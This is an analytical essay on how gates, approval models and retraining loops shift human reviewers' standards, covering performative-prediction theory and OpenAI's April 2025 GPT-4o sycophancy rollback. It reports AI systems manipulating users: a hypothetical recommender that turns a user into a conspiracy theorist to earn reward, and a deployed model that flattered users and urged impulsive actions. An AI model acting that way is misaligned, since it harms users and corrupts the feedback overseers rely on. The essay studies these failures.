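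A reviewer of code or research has to notice a flaw in a long document and then decide whether it is bad enough for rejection. Seeing filtered outputs could therefore make her miss serious errors more often while she grows stricter about minor ones that are easy to see. She might approve a program with a hidden security hole and reject another for its variable names. An approval model trained on her verdicts would learn both habits.

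### When a filtered flow makes reviewers stricter or laxer

Feedback explains much of the difference between these results. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues showed online participants two series of 600 dots and analysed the answers of 51 people. Participants learned whether each answer was correct in one series but got no feedback in the other. In both, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots. Participants then called more dots blue when they had no feedback, as in the earlier experiments, but fewer when they had it. Their ability to tell the colours apart stayed about the same.

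Lyu and colleagues suggest that people monitor different things depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, a reviewer can notice only that she is rejecting less than before, and she may compensate by rejecting more borderline work. A reviewer who gets feedback can see her errors. Suppose she wrongly rejects 10% of good work and wrongly approves 10% of bad work. If 50 of 100 items are bad, she makes on average five errors of each kind. If only five are bad, she makes on average 9.5 wrongful rejections and 0.5 wrongful approvals. Nearly all the mistakes she hears about are then wrongful rejections, so she becomes more lenient.

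Earlier feedback can also have a lasting effect. In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy, in one series with feedback and one without. During the series without feedback, the category widened if that series came first, but not if it followed the series with feedback. Participants seem to have kept the cautious habits they had just learned.

In the meta-analysis, feedback after every item likewise increased the shift towards "no target" in visual search, by about one standard deviation compared with no feedback, though the interval was wide (0.08 to 1.86). Feedback summaries after a block of items had no reliable effect, but all six of those estimates came from one publication. Caruso and colleagues also describe newer studies of driving hazards and cancerous blood cells, in which rare targets made people more cautious with feedback but did not reliably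 shift their judgments without it.

Professional reviewers usually get feedback that is late and one-sided. An engineer may hear weeks later about a bug she approved, but she rarely learns that a change she rejected would have worked. Hearing only about missed flaws should make reviewers stricter. In a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated reports of missed cancers after each block led people to report cancer too readily. A company that publicises every bug its reviewers let through could have a similar effect on them.

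Whether reviewers become stricter or more lenient also depends on which work the gate withholds from them. *How one block of trials influences the next* notes that cancer may appear on 0.5% of images in a screening programme but is much more common among images that a first check has marked as suspicious. Similarly, flaws become rarer in the work reviewers see if the gate blocks bad work, and more common if it approves good work itself and sends them the doubtful cases. Going by the dot experiments, reviewers without feedback should become stricter about borderline work when flaws are rarer and more lenient when they are more common.

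Learned models can shift in the opposite direction from people. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small recurrent neural network on a sequence, labelled by a fixed rule, in which one of two categories became rare. When tested on a similarly unbalanced set, the network correctly classified only 61% of the items in the rare category and assigned the rest to the common one. Networks of other sizes gave similar results. If rejections become rare, an approval model trained to maximise accuracy may start predicting approval for borderline work, while reviewers who get no feedback become more likely to reject it.

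### A cut-off that keeps rising

Albrecht and Spektor discuss range-frequency theory as an explanation for why categories widen. According to this theory, people judge an item partly by where it lies between the worst and best items they have seen, and partly by its rank among those items. If an item has quality q, this can be written as

judged position = w · (q − worst) / (best − worst) + (1 − w) · (share of items seen that are worse)

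where w is a weight between 0 and 1.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and reviewers reject whatever they judge to be in the worst fifth of the work they see. At first they see everything, so their cut-off is 20. The company trains a gate on their verdicts, and it blocks all work below 20.

Reviewers now see work from 20 to 100. The judged position of an item of quality 30 falls from 0.3 to (30 − 20) / 80 = 0.125 on both parts of the formula, so they reject it. Their new cut-off is 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 36. After the company retrains the gate to match, reviewers see only work above 36, and their cut-off rises to 36 + 0.2 × 64 = 48.8. After n rounds, the cut-off is 100 × (1 − 0.8^n).

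The middle column of the table shows reviewers whose cut-off is the average of this relative standard and a fixed standard of 20.

| Round | Fully relative standard | Half relative, half fixed | Fixed standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 36 | 28 | 20 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 31.2 | 20 |
| 5 | 67.2 | 33.0 | 20 |
| 10 | 89.3 | 33.3 | 20 |

Reviewers with a fully relative standard approve 80% of what they see in every round, so their approval rate does not show that their standard is rising. Meanwhile, the share of all submissions that meets the latest cut-off falls from 80% to 64% and then to 51.2%. Each retraining also looks like a justified correction, because the reviewers are rejecting work that the old gate passed.

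A fully relative standard is an extreme assumption. Levari's participants would have had to move their boundary almost halfway into the purple range to keep calling half of the dots blue when only 6% came from the blue half of the spectrum. The published curves differ mainly in the middle of the spectrum, which suggests a smaller move. With a half-relative standard, the cut-off stops rising at about 33. Mathematical models of retraining give the general conditions for such a loop to settle.

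A hard gate could, however, have a stronger effect than the experiments did, because a gate that works perfectly removes extreme examples altogether. In the experiments, they became rare but still appeared occasionally. Albrecht and Spektor cite a 2022 study by Levari in which more extreme examples of the rare category kept borderline items at the same relative position, which weakened or removed the widening. Showing reviewers some very bad work might therefore help keep their standards steady.

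Getting used to mediocre work would instead lower reviewers' standards. If their cut-off fell by a fifth each round, it would go from 20 to 16 and then 12.8. But a gate set at 20 would hide this change, because reviewers, like Cursor's users, can't show that they would accept work they never see. A gate that learns only from the work it lets through can therefore track a rising cut-off more easily than a falling one.

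Reviewers do, however, keep seeing flaws that the gate doesn't recognise. Suppose AI-written code often contains needless comments, and reviewers at first reject half of the changes that have them. If the comments become so common that reviewers reject only a tenth of these changes, the retrained gate will learn to pass them. The experiment in which blue dots became more common is a small-scale parallel. The gate could therefore become more lenient about the flaws it misses while becoming stricter about those it filters out.

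### Criteria that change during grading

People who evaluate AI outputs often have to work out their criteria as they go, rather than being given a category in advance, as people were in the psychology experiments. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this with EvalGen, a tool that builds automatic checks for a language model's outputs. A user describes what a good output needs, or accepts the tool's suggestions, and marks some outputs as good or bad. EvalGen generates several versions of each check, as program code or as instructions to another language model, and keeps the version that best matches the user's marks.

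Nine people who build products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. The task was to extract well-known people, places or organisations from 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. Five of the nine changed their criteria while grading the model's outputs, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and reinterpreted existing ones to fit what the model tended to produce.

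Two participants at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Within one short session, this standard became more lenient while new criteria made others stricter. Another participant had to reconsider whether to let the model name Nike when the tweet mentioned it only in a hashtag. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

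Participants' efforts to be consistent could also hide changes in their standards. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier marks, although it no longer seemed bad.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have let participants settle their criteria, because the criteria depended on the outputs and new outputs would keep arriving. They compare this with teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover common mistakes. But a study with nine volunteers and one main task can't show how often people would keep revising their criteria after weeks of use. The study also had no comparison group that graded the same outputs again without seeing new ones, so some marks may have changed because of random inconsistency rather than new criteria.

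In a later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria for judging a language model's answers, once after reading only the prompt and again after reading the output. They had five language models do the same.

The criteria changed between the two stages, which confirms the earlier finding, and they also became more alike. After reading the output, experts, lay users and language models all wrote criteria about features visible in it. Experts reacted to errors and lay users to gaps, while the language models did neither. Szymanski and colleagues warn that criteria written this way can overfit to flawed answers.

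This convergence suggests that criteria drift is at least partly a reaction to the particular outputs people read. Someone who reads an answer with a poor diagram may add a rule about diagrams, but might have added one about tone after reading a different answer. Some revisions are still discoveries. A dietitian who spots dangerous advice and adds a rule against it has probably put into words a standard she already held. Experts also wrote many of their fact-based criteria after reading only the prompt, so those criteria can't have come from the output.

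Randomly assigning two groups of people to see different outputs would help show whether people discover standards they already had or form them in response to what they see. If both groups ended up with the same criteria, they would probably have discovered standards they already shared. If each group's criteria fitted only the outputs it had seen, an approval model built on them would go out of date as soon as a new language model made different mistakes.

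### Judgments after contact with AI verdicts

Reviewers may also see what the gate predicts, for example as a score beside each item. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested what happens when people work with a biased AI system. Participants in one experiment saw groups of faces and judged whether the faces looked more happy or more sad on average. They were slightly biased and answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time. New participants who saw the network's answers gradually became more likely to answer "more sad".

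A predictor can enlarge a small bias because it picks the most probable answer. If reviewers approve a borderline kind of design 55% of the time, an accurate approval model will predict approval for every such design. Reviewers who follow these predictions will approve more than 55%, and a model retrained on their verdicts will estimate a higher probability of approval.

Glickman and Sharot found that the AI system influenced participants more than other people did, and that participants often underestimated its influence. The effect was sometimes helpful, since an accurate system made people's own judgments more accurate. The experiments show that people learn from a system's judgments whether or not those judgments are accurate.

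AI-suggested labels raise the same problem for training data. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara tested 410 annotators on tasks that had more than one reasonable answer. Suggestions from a language model made annotators more confident but not faster. Annotators often adopted the suggestions, which changed the distribution of labels. When the researchers used these labels to test language models, the models appeared more accurate.

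The same thing could hide the fact that a gate is out of date. Suppose a reviewer working alone would agree with the gate 80% of the time. If she sees its predictions first and adopts them in half of the cases where she would have disagreed, measured agreement rises to 90%. The gate has not improved, but half of the disagreements that would have counted against it are no longer recorded. Asking reviewers for a verdict before showing them the prediction would avoid this direct influence, although they may still remember what the gate predicted for similar work.

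Researchers can also change people's stated preferences on purpose, as Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues did in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). Every method of learning from preferences assumes a rule connecting what people want with what they choose. Someone comparing two short clips of a game, for example, might prefer the one that earned more points, or the one in which the player made better decisions from a worse position. In three studies, the researchers showed people the quantities behind one rule, trained them to follow a rule, or reworded the question. All three interventions brought people's choices closer to the rule the learning method assumed.

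The aim was to change how people expressed their goals without changing the goals themselves. This can make an approval model more accurate by removing a mismatch between the reviewer and the model. It also means that new training for reviewers or a reworded form can change verdicts, as new guidelines can, even when nobody's underlying standard has changed.

### From short tasks to professional review

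The students on the mock ethics board judged proposals of about 25 words, and their decisions affected no one. Professional reviewers spend much longer on each item, follow written rules, discuss hard cases and may have to answer for mistakes. These differences could keep their standards steadier. But professionals work behind a gate for months instead of an hour, so a small change in each round has time to add up.

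Expertise may even reverse the effect. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices reported fractures more readily when fractures were rare, while experts reported them more readily when they were common. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it is a reason not to assume that experienced reviewers will behave like students. The radiologists in the mammography study also became less likely to report cancer when it was rare, although they were searching for a target rather than classifying a plainly visible one.

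In a large field experiment reported in *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (2025), Nitya Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and offered the reviewers AI-written comments on them. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews, and the revised reviews were longer and more informative. AI feedback can therefore change what researchers write, but the experiment was about the clarity and usefulness of reviews and did not test whether reviewers later applied a different standard to papers.

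No published field experiment seems to have randomly assigned professional code or research reviewers to filtered or unfiltered work and then compared their standards. Such a study could give half of the reviewers only work that passed the filter and the other half a random sample of all work. Both groups would judge the same borderline items at the start and at intervals afterwards. If the filtered group came to reject 60% of these items while the other group still rejected 50%, about 385 independent verdicts from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those verdicts would have to come from many reviewers. The study should also return the filtered group to unfiltered work at the end to find out whether the stricter standard lasts.

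## Mathematical models of retraining when predictions change the people they predict

Mathematical models of the feedback loop between a gate and its reviewers show when the loop settles and where, given assumptions about how strongly people respond to predictions.

### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if it influences its own outcome. A forecast of light traffic attracts drivers, which makes the forecast wrong. A platform that expects people to like a video displays it prominently, so more people watch it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasts are self-defeating because people act on them.

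In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, then R(p) = p for at least one p, and publishing that forecast leads to the outcome it predicts.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) extended this reasoning to machine learning in *Performative Prediction*, an earlier paper with the same main title. They describe a model by its parameters, θ, and write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it. For an approval model, the data are artifacts and verdicts. All three factors in the formula can depend on θ, because developers may adapt their work to the gate, the gate may affect who reviews what, and reviewers may change their standards.

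Each retraining finds the model that best fits the data produced under the previous one:

θ_new = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ_old)

A stable point is a model that stays the same when it is retrained on data collected under it. A company can test for one by collecting data under its current model, retraining, and checking whether the new model does any better on that data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data give no reason to change the model even if a different one would have a lower error once people responded to it.

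### A loop with one variable

Suppose reviewers give a certain kind of design an average score of 3 out of 10. The company then starts showing them a model's prediction before they score, which raises their average:

average score = 3 + 0.4 × prediction

The first model learned from the old scores, so it predicts 3. Each retraining sets the prediction to the latest average score.

| Model's prediction | Reviewers' average score | Error |
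|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 4.2 | 4.68 | 0.48 |
| 4.68 | 4.87 | 0.19 |
| 4.87 | 4.95 | 0.08 |

The prediction approaches 5, where the average score is 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 and the error is zero. The model raised the average from 3 to 5, although the error column makes it look as if the model was catching up with a change in reviewers' standards. So a model can agree perfectly with reviewers even when it has changed their standards.

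Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a model can achieve low error: learning, which means fitting people as they are, and steering, which means changing them to make them easier to predict. Retraining in this loop is intended only for learning, but it still changes the reviewers. Low error alone can't show how much of each has occurred.

The rule is score = s + b × prediction, where s is the score independent of the prediction and b is the strength of the feedback. The stable point is s / (1 − b), and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by b. At b = 0.4, five retrainings close 99% of the gap. At b = 0.9, that takes 44 retrainings, or 11 years if the company retrains every quarter. Convergence this slow would look like endless drift to the company.

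At b = 1, no stable point exists. The predictions go 3, 6, 9, 12, and keep rising by 3. At b = 1.2, they go 3, 6.6, 10.9, 16.1, and the steps grow. A real scale has a maximum, so scores would rise until they reached it. With a maximum of 10 and an independent score of 3, scores rise to the maximum for any feedback of 0.7 or more. A model that predicts 10 would then match reviewers' scores exactly, but if other designs had also reached the maximum, its predictions wouldn't distinguish good designs from bad ones.

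Feedback can also be negative if reviewers resist the model. At b = −0.5, the predictions are 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.88 and so on, settling at 2. At b = −1, they alternate between 3 and 0 forever.

The rising cut-off calculated from range-frequency theory follows the same kind of rule, with b equal to 0.8 for a fully relative standard and 0.4 for a half-relative one. Both loops settle, but the fully relative one settles only at a cut-off of 100, where the gate blocks essentially everything.

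### The condition for convergence

Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition for models with many parameters. It uses three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data respond to the model. If two models are a distance d apart, the Wasserstein distance between their data distributions is at most εd.
- Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes. If the data or the parameters change by one unit, the slope changes by at most β.
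- Strong convexity, γ, sets a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards. The slope of the average loss grows by at least γ for every unit of distance from its lowest point.

If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model.

If two models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most εβd at any given parameter setting. Each slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance, so the lowest points of the two losses, which are the retrained models, are at most εβd/γ apart. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining shrinks the distance towards zero, and every starting model converges to the same final model.

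In the one-variable loop with squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.4. The condition is therefore ε < 1, and each round multiplies the distance by 0.4, as in the table.

Retraining may fail to converge if any of the assumptions is dropped. This can happen when ε is γ/β or more. For a loss that isn't strongly convex, Perdomo and colleagues give a case where retraining flips between 1 and −1 however weak the feedback is. A sudden response can also remove the stable point. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Reviewers would have this effect if they always rejected what the gate recommended and approved what it didn't.

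The theorem assumes unlimited data. With a limited number of verdicts per round, Perdomo and colleagues guarantee only that the model gets and stays close to the stable point, and only if ε is below half of γ/β. The number of verdicts their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Real retraining loops may settle with far fewer, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### A stable model and the best achievable model

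Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss when each model is measured on the data that its own use produces. They use the example of a biased coin to show that performative optimality differs from stability, and the same arithmetic can describe reviewers.

Suppose reviewers working alone approve 70% of one kind of design and 30% of another, and the two kinds are equally common. When reviewers see a prediction, their approval rate moves away from 50% by a fifth of the prediction's own distance from 50%. For the first kind,

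approval rate = 70% + 0.2 × (prediction − 50%)

The stable model predicts 75% approval for the first kind and 25% for the second, because reviewers then approve at those rates. But the model with the lowest average squared error predicts 83% and 17%, while reviewers approve 77% and 23%. Its predictions are wrong by about 7 percentage points, yet its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. Its error is lower because exaggerated predictions make reviewers agree more, which makes their verdicts easier to predict.

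"Best" here means only lowest prediction error. A company that minimised error after deployment would have a reason to push reviewers towards uniform verdicts, whether or not those verdicts were better. Ordinary retraining doesn't create this incentive because it takes the current data as given.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the distance between a stable model and the best one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when the data change by one unit. When people barely respond to the model, ε is small, so a stable model is close to the best one.

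### Stable signals under strong feedback

The convergence theorem covers only weak feedback, but a gate that determines what people see could have a strong influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses this case by dividing the average verdict on an artifact x into two parts:

average verdict = s(x) + b × f(x)

Here f(x) is the model's prediction and b is the strength of the feedback. The stable signal, s(x), is the part of the verdict that does not depend on the model. Hardt's example is how long people watch a video, which depends on the video's quality and on how prominently the platform displays it.

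A stable signal is not necessarily a good standard. If reviewers have always marked down unfamiliar programming styles, the signal includes that prejudice.

Strong feedback makes ordinary retraining diverge, but regularisation can stop this. Hardt adds a penalty of δ × f(x)² to the squared error, which favours small predictions. The retrained model then predicts

new prediction = (s(x) + b × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

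The predictions converge if b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With s = 3 and b = 1.2, they diverged earlier, but with δ = 1 each new prediction is 1.5 + 0.6 × the old one, so they go 3, 3.3, 3.48, and settle at 3.75.

The loop is stable, but reviewers who see a prediction of 3.75 give a score of 3 + 1.2 × 3.75 = 7.5, which is twice the prediction and two and a half times the score they would have given without the model. The model still ranks designs correctly. If three designs have stable signals of 3, 2 and 1, its predictions settle at 3.75, 2.5 and 1.25, which are in the right order and proportion. A gate that picks the best few designs would still work, but one with a fixed passing score would need a new threshold.

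In a second method, normalisation, the company rescales all the predictions after each retraining so that their overall size is 1, then deploys the rescaled model. Hardt treats the predictions for all artifacts as a single arrow and measures the angle φ between this arrow and the stable signal. Each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most b / (α + b), where α is the size of the stable signal. This factor is below 1 however strong the positive feedback is, so the arrow turns towards the signal unless it started in exactly the opposite direction.

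Convergence can be slow. Hardt writes that if clicks depend 90% on a platform's own ranking and 10% on quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. The factor per round in that case is 0.9, so reducing tan(φ/2) by 99% could take 44 rounds.

Retraining is also guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if feedback affects all artifacts equally. Suppose design A has a stable signal of 3 and feedback of 0.2, while design B has a signal of 2.5 and feedback of 0.5, perhaps because reviewers rely more on the model for unfamiliar work. Ordinary retraining settles on 3 / 0.8 = 3.75 for A and 2.5 / 0.5 = 5 for B, which reverses their order. Hardt allows for unequal feedback and shows that the stable point may no longer match the signal. His guarantee for normalised retraining in that case needs an extra assumption, which this example violates.

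The results also apply to approve-or-reject verdicts if the feedback acts on log-odds, the logarithm of the approval probability divided by the rejection probability. If reviewers working alone approve 62% of one kind of design and 38% of another, feedback of 0.4 moves the rates to about 70% and 30%. Feedback of 0.8 moves them to about 92% and 8%, turning a mild preference into a strong one.

### Measuring feedback from two retrainings

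If this rule holds exactly, a company can calculate the strength of the feedback from any two successive retrainings without waiting for the loop to settle. Divide the second change in the prediction by the first, and multiply by 1 + δ if the training used the penalty. In the original loop, the predictions went from 3 to 4.2 to 4.68, so

b = (4.68 − 4.2) / (4.2 − 3) = 0.4

The stable signal is 4.2 − 0.4 × 3 = 3, and the stable point is 3 / (1 − 0.4) = 5. The company could therefore learn after two rounds that reviewers would have given a score of 3 without the model.

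The calculation fails if standards are also changing for other reasons, as Hardt notes. Suppose the independent score rises from 3 to 3.3 between the two retrainings. The second retraining then gives 3.3 + 0.4 × 4.2 = 4.98, and the formula gives feedback of 0.65 instead of 0.4. It also estimates the independent score at 2.25, although the true score has risen to 3.3.

Noise in people's judgments also makes b hard to estimate precisely. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and each retraining uses 100 of them, the 95% interval for b would run from about 0.05 to 0.75. Combining data from many kinds of design would narrow the interval, but only if they share the same feedback strength.

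### Training on the gate's own decisions

Some companies might save money by training on the gate's decisions as well as human verdicts. Hardt studied the equivalent problem for language models trained on a mix of real text and text from earlier models. If a fraction λ of each training set comes from the latest model, each round of training multiplies the remaining error by λ. With 10% human verdicts, λ is 0.9, so the error still shrinks toward zero, by 10% each round.

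Keeping all the old data makes the error shrink much more slowly. If each round adds the same number of labels and 10% of them are human, the error after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. This calculation assumes the human verdicts stay independent of the gate, so it does not cover reviewers whose own standards shift.

### Systems that gain from changing people

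Retraining a predictor can change people as a side effect, but a system that chooses its actions to win approval may also gain from changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a system that acts in steps and receives a reward at each one. In the extended version, the reward depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

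In their main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob values the system doing nothing at +10 and seeing the theories at −100. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then values seeing more of them at +100 and the system doing nothing at −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his natural state.

Suppose the system maximises the total of Bob's evaluations, where Bob judges each step as he is at the time. Over n steps, doing nothing scores 10n. Showing him theories at every step scores −100 on the first step and 100 on each later step, for a total of 100 × (n − 2). Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 versus 0), but showing him theories scores higher over three steps (100 versus 30) and over ten (800 versus 100).

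An up-to-date approval model would not prevent this. Bob does approve after he has changed, so the model would predict his approval correctly. It would therefore reward influence that a model of the original Bob would have penalised.

Freezing the model creates a different problem. If developers learn Bob's preferences while he is a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. Even if he returned to his natural state by chance, the system would influence him again, because it would still be serving his earlier preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining may not undo it, because Bob in his influenced state will again say that he wants the theories. A frozen gate could have a similar effect on new reviewers, who would have little chance to develop other standards if they only saw work that met the old ones.

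A frozen model can also lead people to abandon the preferences it represents. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one even after he wants to stop.

Planning only one step ahead does not reliably remove the incentive to influence people. A one-step system would leave the natural Bob alone, but it would choose clickbait for a user who enjoys it now but will trust the platform less afterwards. A system that planned further ahead would account for that loss of trust, but slower forms of influence would also become worthwhile.

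### Whose standard to follow over time

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that such a system could pursue. The last column applies when Bob starts in his natural state and the system runs for at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness | Result for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can reward influence that pays off later | Influences him |
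| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections | Influences him |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences | Does nothing |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them develop further | Does nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | May allow little useful action | Does nothing |
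| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Misses long-term harm | Does nothing |
| Privileged reward | One state that the designer selects | Requires a judgment about which state is right | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | May allow only inaction | Does nothing |

ParetoUD accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. It then rules out a policy if another acceptable policy is better for some versions and no worse for the rest. Bob's two versions disagree so strongly that the only policy left is to do nothing.

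Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful in some settings. They place standard RLHF closest to the final-reward objective, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

The numbers alone don't determine which standard is right. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, whose AI trainer can urge her to exercise. She is tired and dislikes being urged, but welcomes it once she has more energy. Her evaluations are numerically identical to Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to encourage Diana but would not want the other system to convert Bob, and no rule based only on the numbers can permit the first without permitting the second.

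A company makes a similar choice when it decides whose verdicts should train its gate. Verdicts from before the gate existed correspond to initial reward, and verdicts from current reviewers correspond to real-time reward. Verdicts from reviewers who work without the gate come closest to natural shifts, because these reviewers' standards can change but the gate doesn't influence them. But if the gate has taught other reviewers to recognise a security flaw, the company would lose that improvement by relying only on reviewers who work without it.

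These examples show that each objective can fail, but they don't measure how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that developers know how people's evaluations change. In practice, developers would have to infer this from behaviour, which makes choosing an objective even harder.

### How well the assumptions fit human reviewers

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, no matter what people experienced before. This assumption is probably false for human reviewers, since experiments on exposure have found that earlier tasks affect how people respond to later ones. Reviewers may also take time to adjust. Suppose that in each round they move only halfway from their current average to 3 + 0.4 × the prediction. If the average and the first prediction are both 3, the next two predictions are 3.6 and 4.02. The two-step calculation then gives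 feedback of 0.7 and a stable signal of 1.5, although the true values are 0.4 and 3. These errors cancel when the stable point is calculated, so the result is still correct at 5.

Strong convexity is a reasonable assumption for simple models, such as linear regression with a penalty on large weights. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, so the convergence theorem does not apply directly to a gate that uses one. Hardt avoids this problem by working with predictions instead of parameters, but his main results assume that the model can represent the best prediction for every artifact and that the company has unlimited data.

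Hardt also assumes that no kind of artifact disappears from the data. If a kind becomes rarer, the best prediction for each artifact stays the same, but a gate that blocks every artifact of some kind violates the assumption. An audit sample keeps every kind in the data, though rare kinds may still receive too few verdicts for a precise estimate.

In Hardt's simplest model, the prediction for an artifact affects only the verdict on that artifact. But exposure to filtered work changes how people judge borderline artifacts generally, so a prediction that blocks one design can affect the verdict on another. A more general version of his model allows for this by replacing the single number b with a grid of numbers. For a learned model with 50 parameters, identifying the whole grid would take at least 51 retrainings, or more than four years of monthly updates, and people's responses would have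 to stay the same throughout.

None of these works measured feedback among people who review AI outputs. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but they simulated how loan applicants would respond. An organisation that wanted to apply the theorems to its reviewers would therefore have to measure how they respond.

The clearest way to measure the feedback is to vary the predictions on purpose. A company could show a random half of its reviewers predictions that are half a point higher than those the other half sees for the same artifacts. If the first group's average score is 0.2 points higher, the feedback is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Changes in standards from other causes affect both groups, so they don't distort the comparison. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the company would need about 880 independent ratings from each group for an 80% chance of detecting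 the 0.2-point difference, and about 7,200 from each to estimate the feedback to within 0.1.

This experiment measures only the effect of seeing a prediction. Measuring the effect of filtering would take a field experiment that randomly assigns reviewers to filtered or unfiltered work. Continuing either experiment for several months would show whether the response builds up. The sensitivity limit must hold for every pair of models, so one comparison can show that sensitivity is too high but not that it is low enough.

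## Reports from systems in use

Companies rarely publish experiments in which they deliberately vary a gate's predictions. Most evidence about systems in use comes from operators' accounts or from researchers who analysed the records afterwards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

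ChatGPT users can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on those ratings to the ones it already used in reinforcement learning. The new signal presumably came from an approval model, because the answers scored during training are new ones that no user has rated. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

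Changing the weights of two signals can reverse which answer scores higher, even if each signal's scores stay the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the candid answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If the primary signal has only 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points.

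OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test (a comparison of two versions on different users) seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. Its A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage. Thumbs ratings were also used in training, so a model that exploited a flaw in them would have scored well in both training and testing.

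OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking a launch over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good.

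GPT-4o's sycophancy came mainly from a badly chosen signal rather than from drift. OpenAI had just updated the model using new user feedback, and its account mentions no shift in users' standards. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked one answer at the time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. Someone may enjoy being agreed with today and regret the advice next month without changing their idea of good advice.

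Slower drift may have contributed. OpenAI noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. This is artifact shift, and it makes flattery more harmful, because agreeing too readily with someone about leaving a marriage can do more damage than overpraising their spreadsheet. Signals and tests that were adequate for the earlier uses may be less adequate for personal advice.

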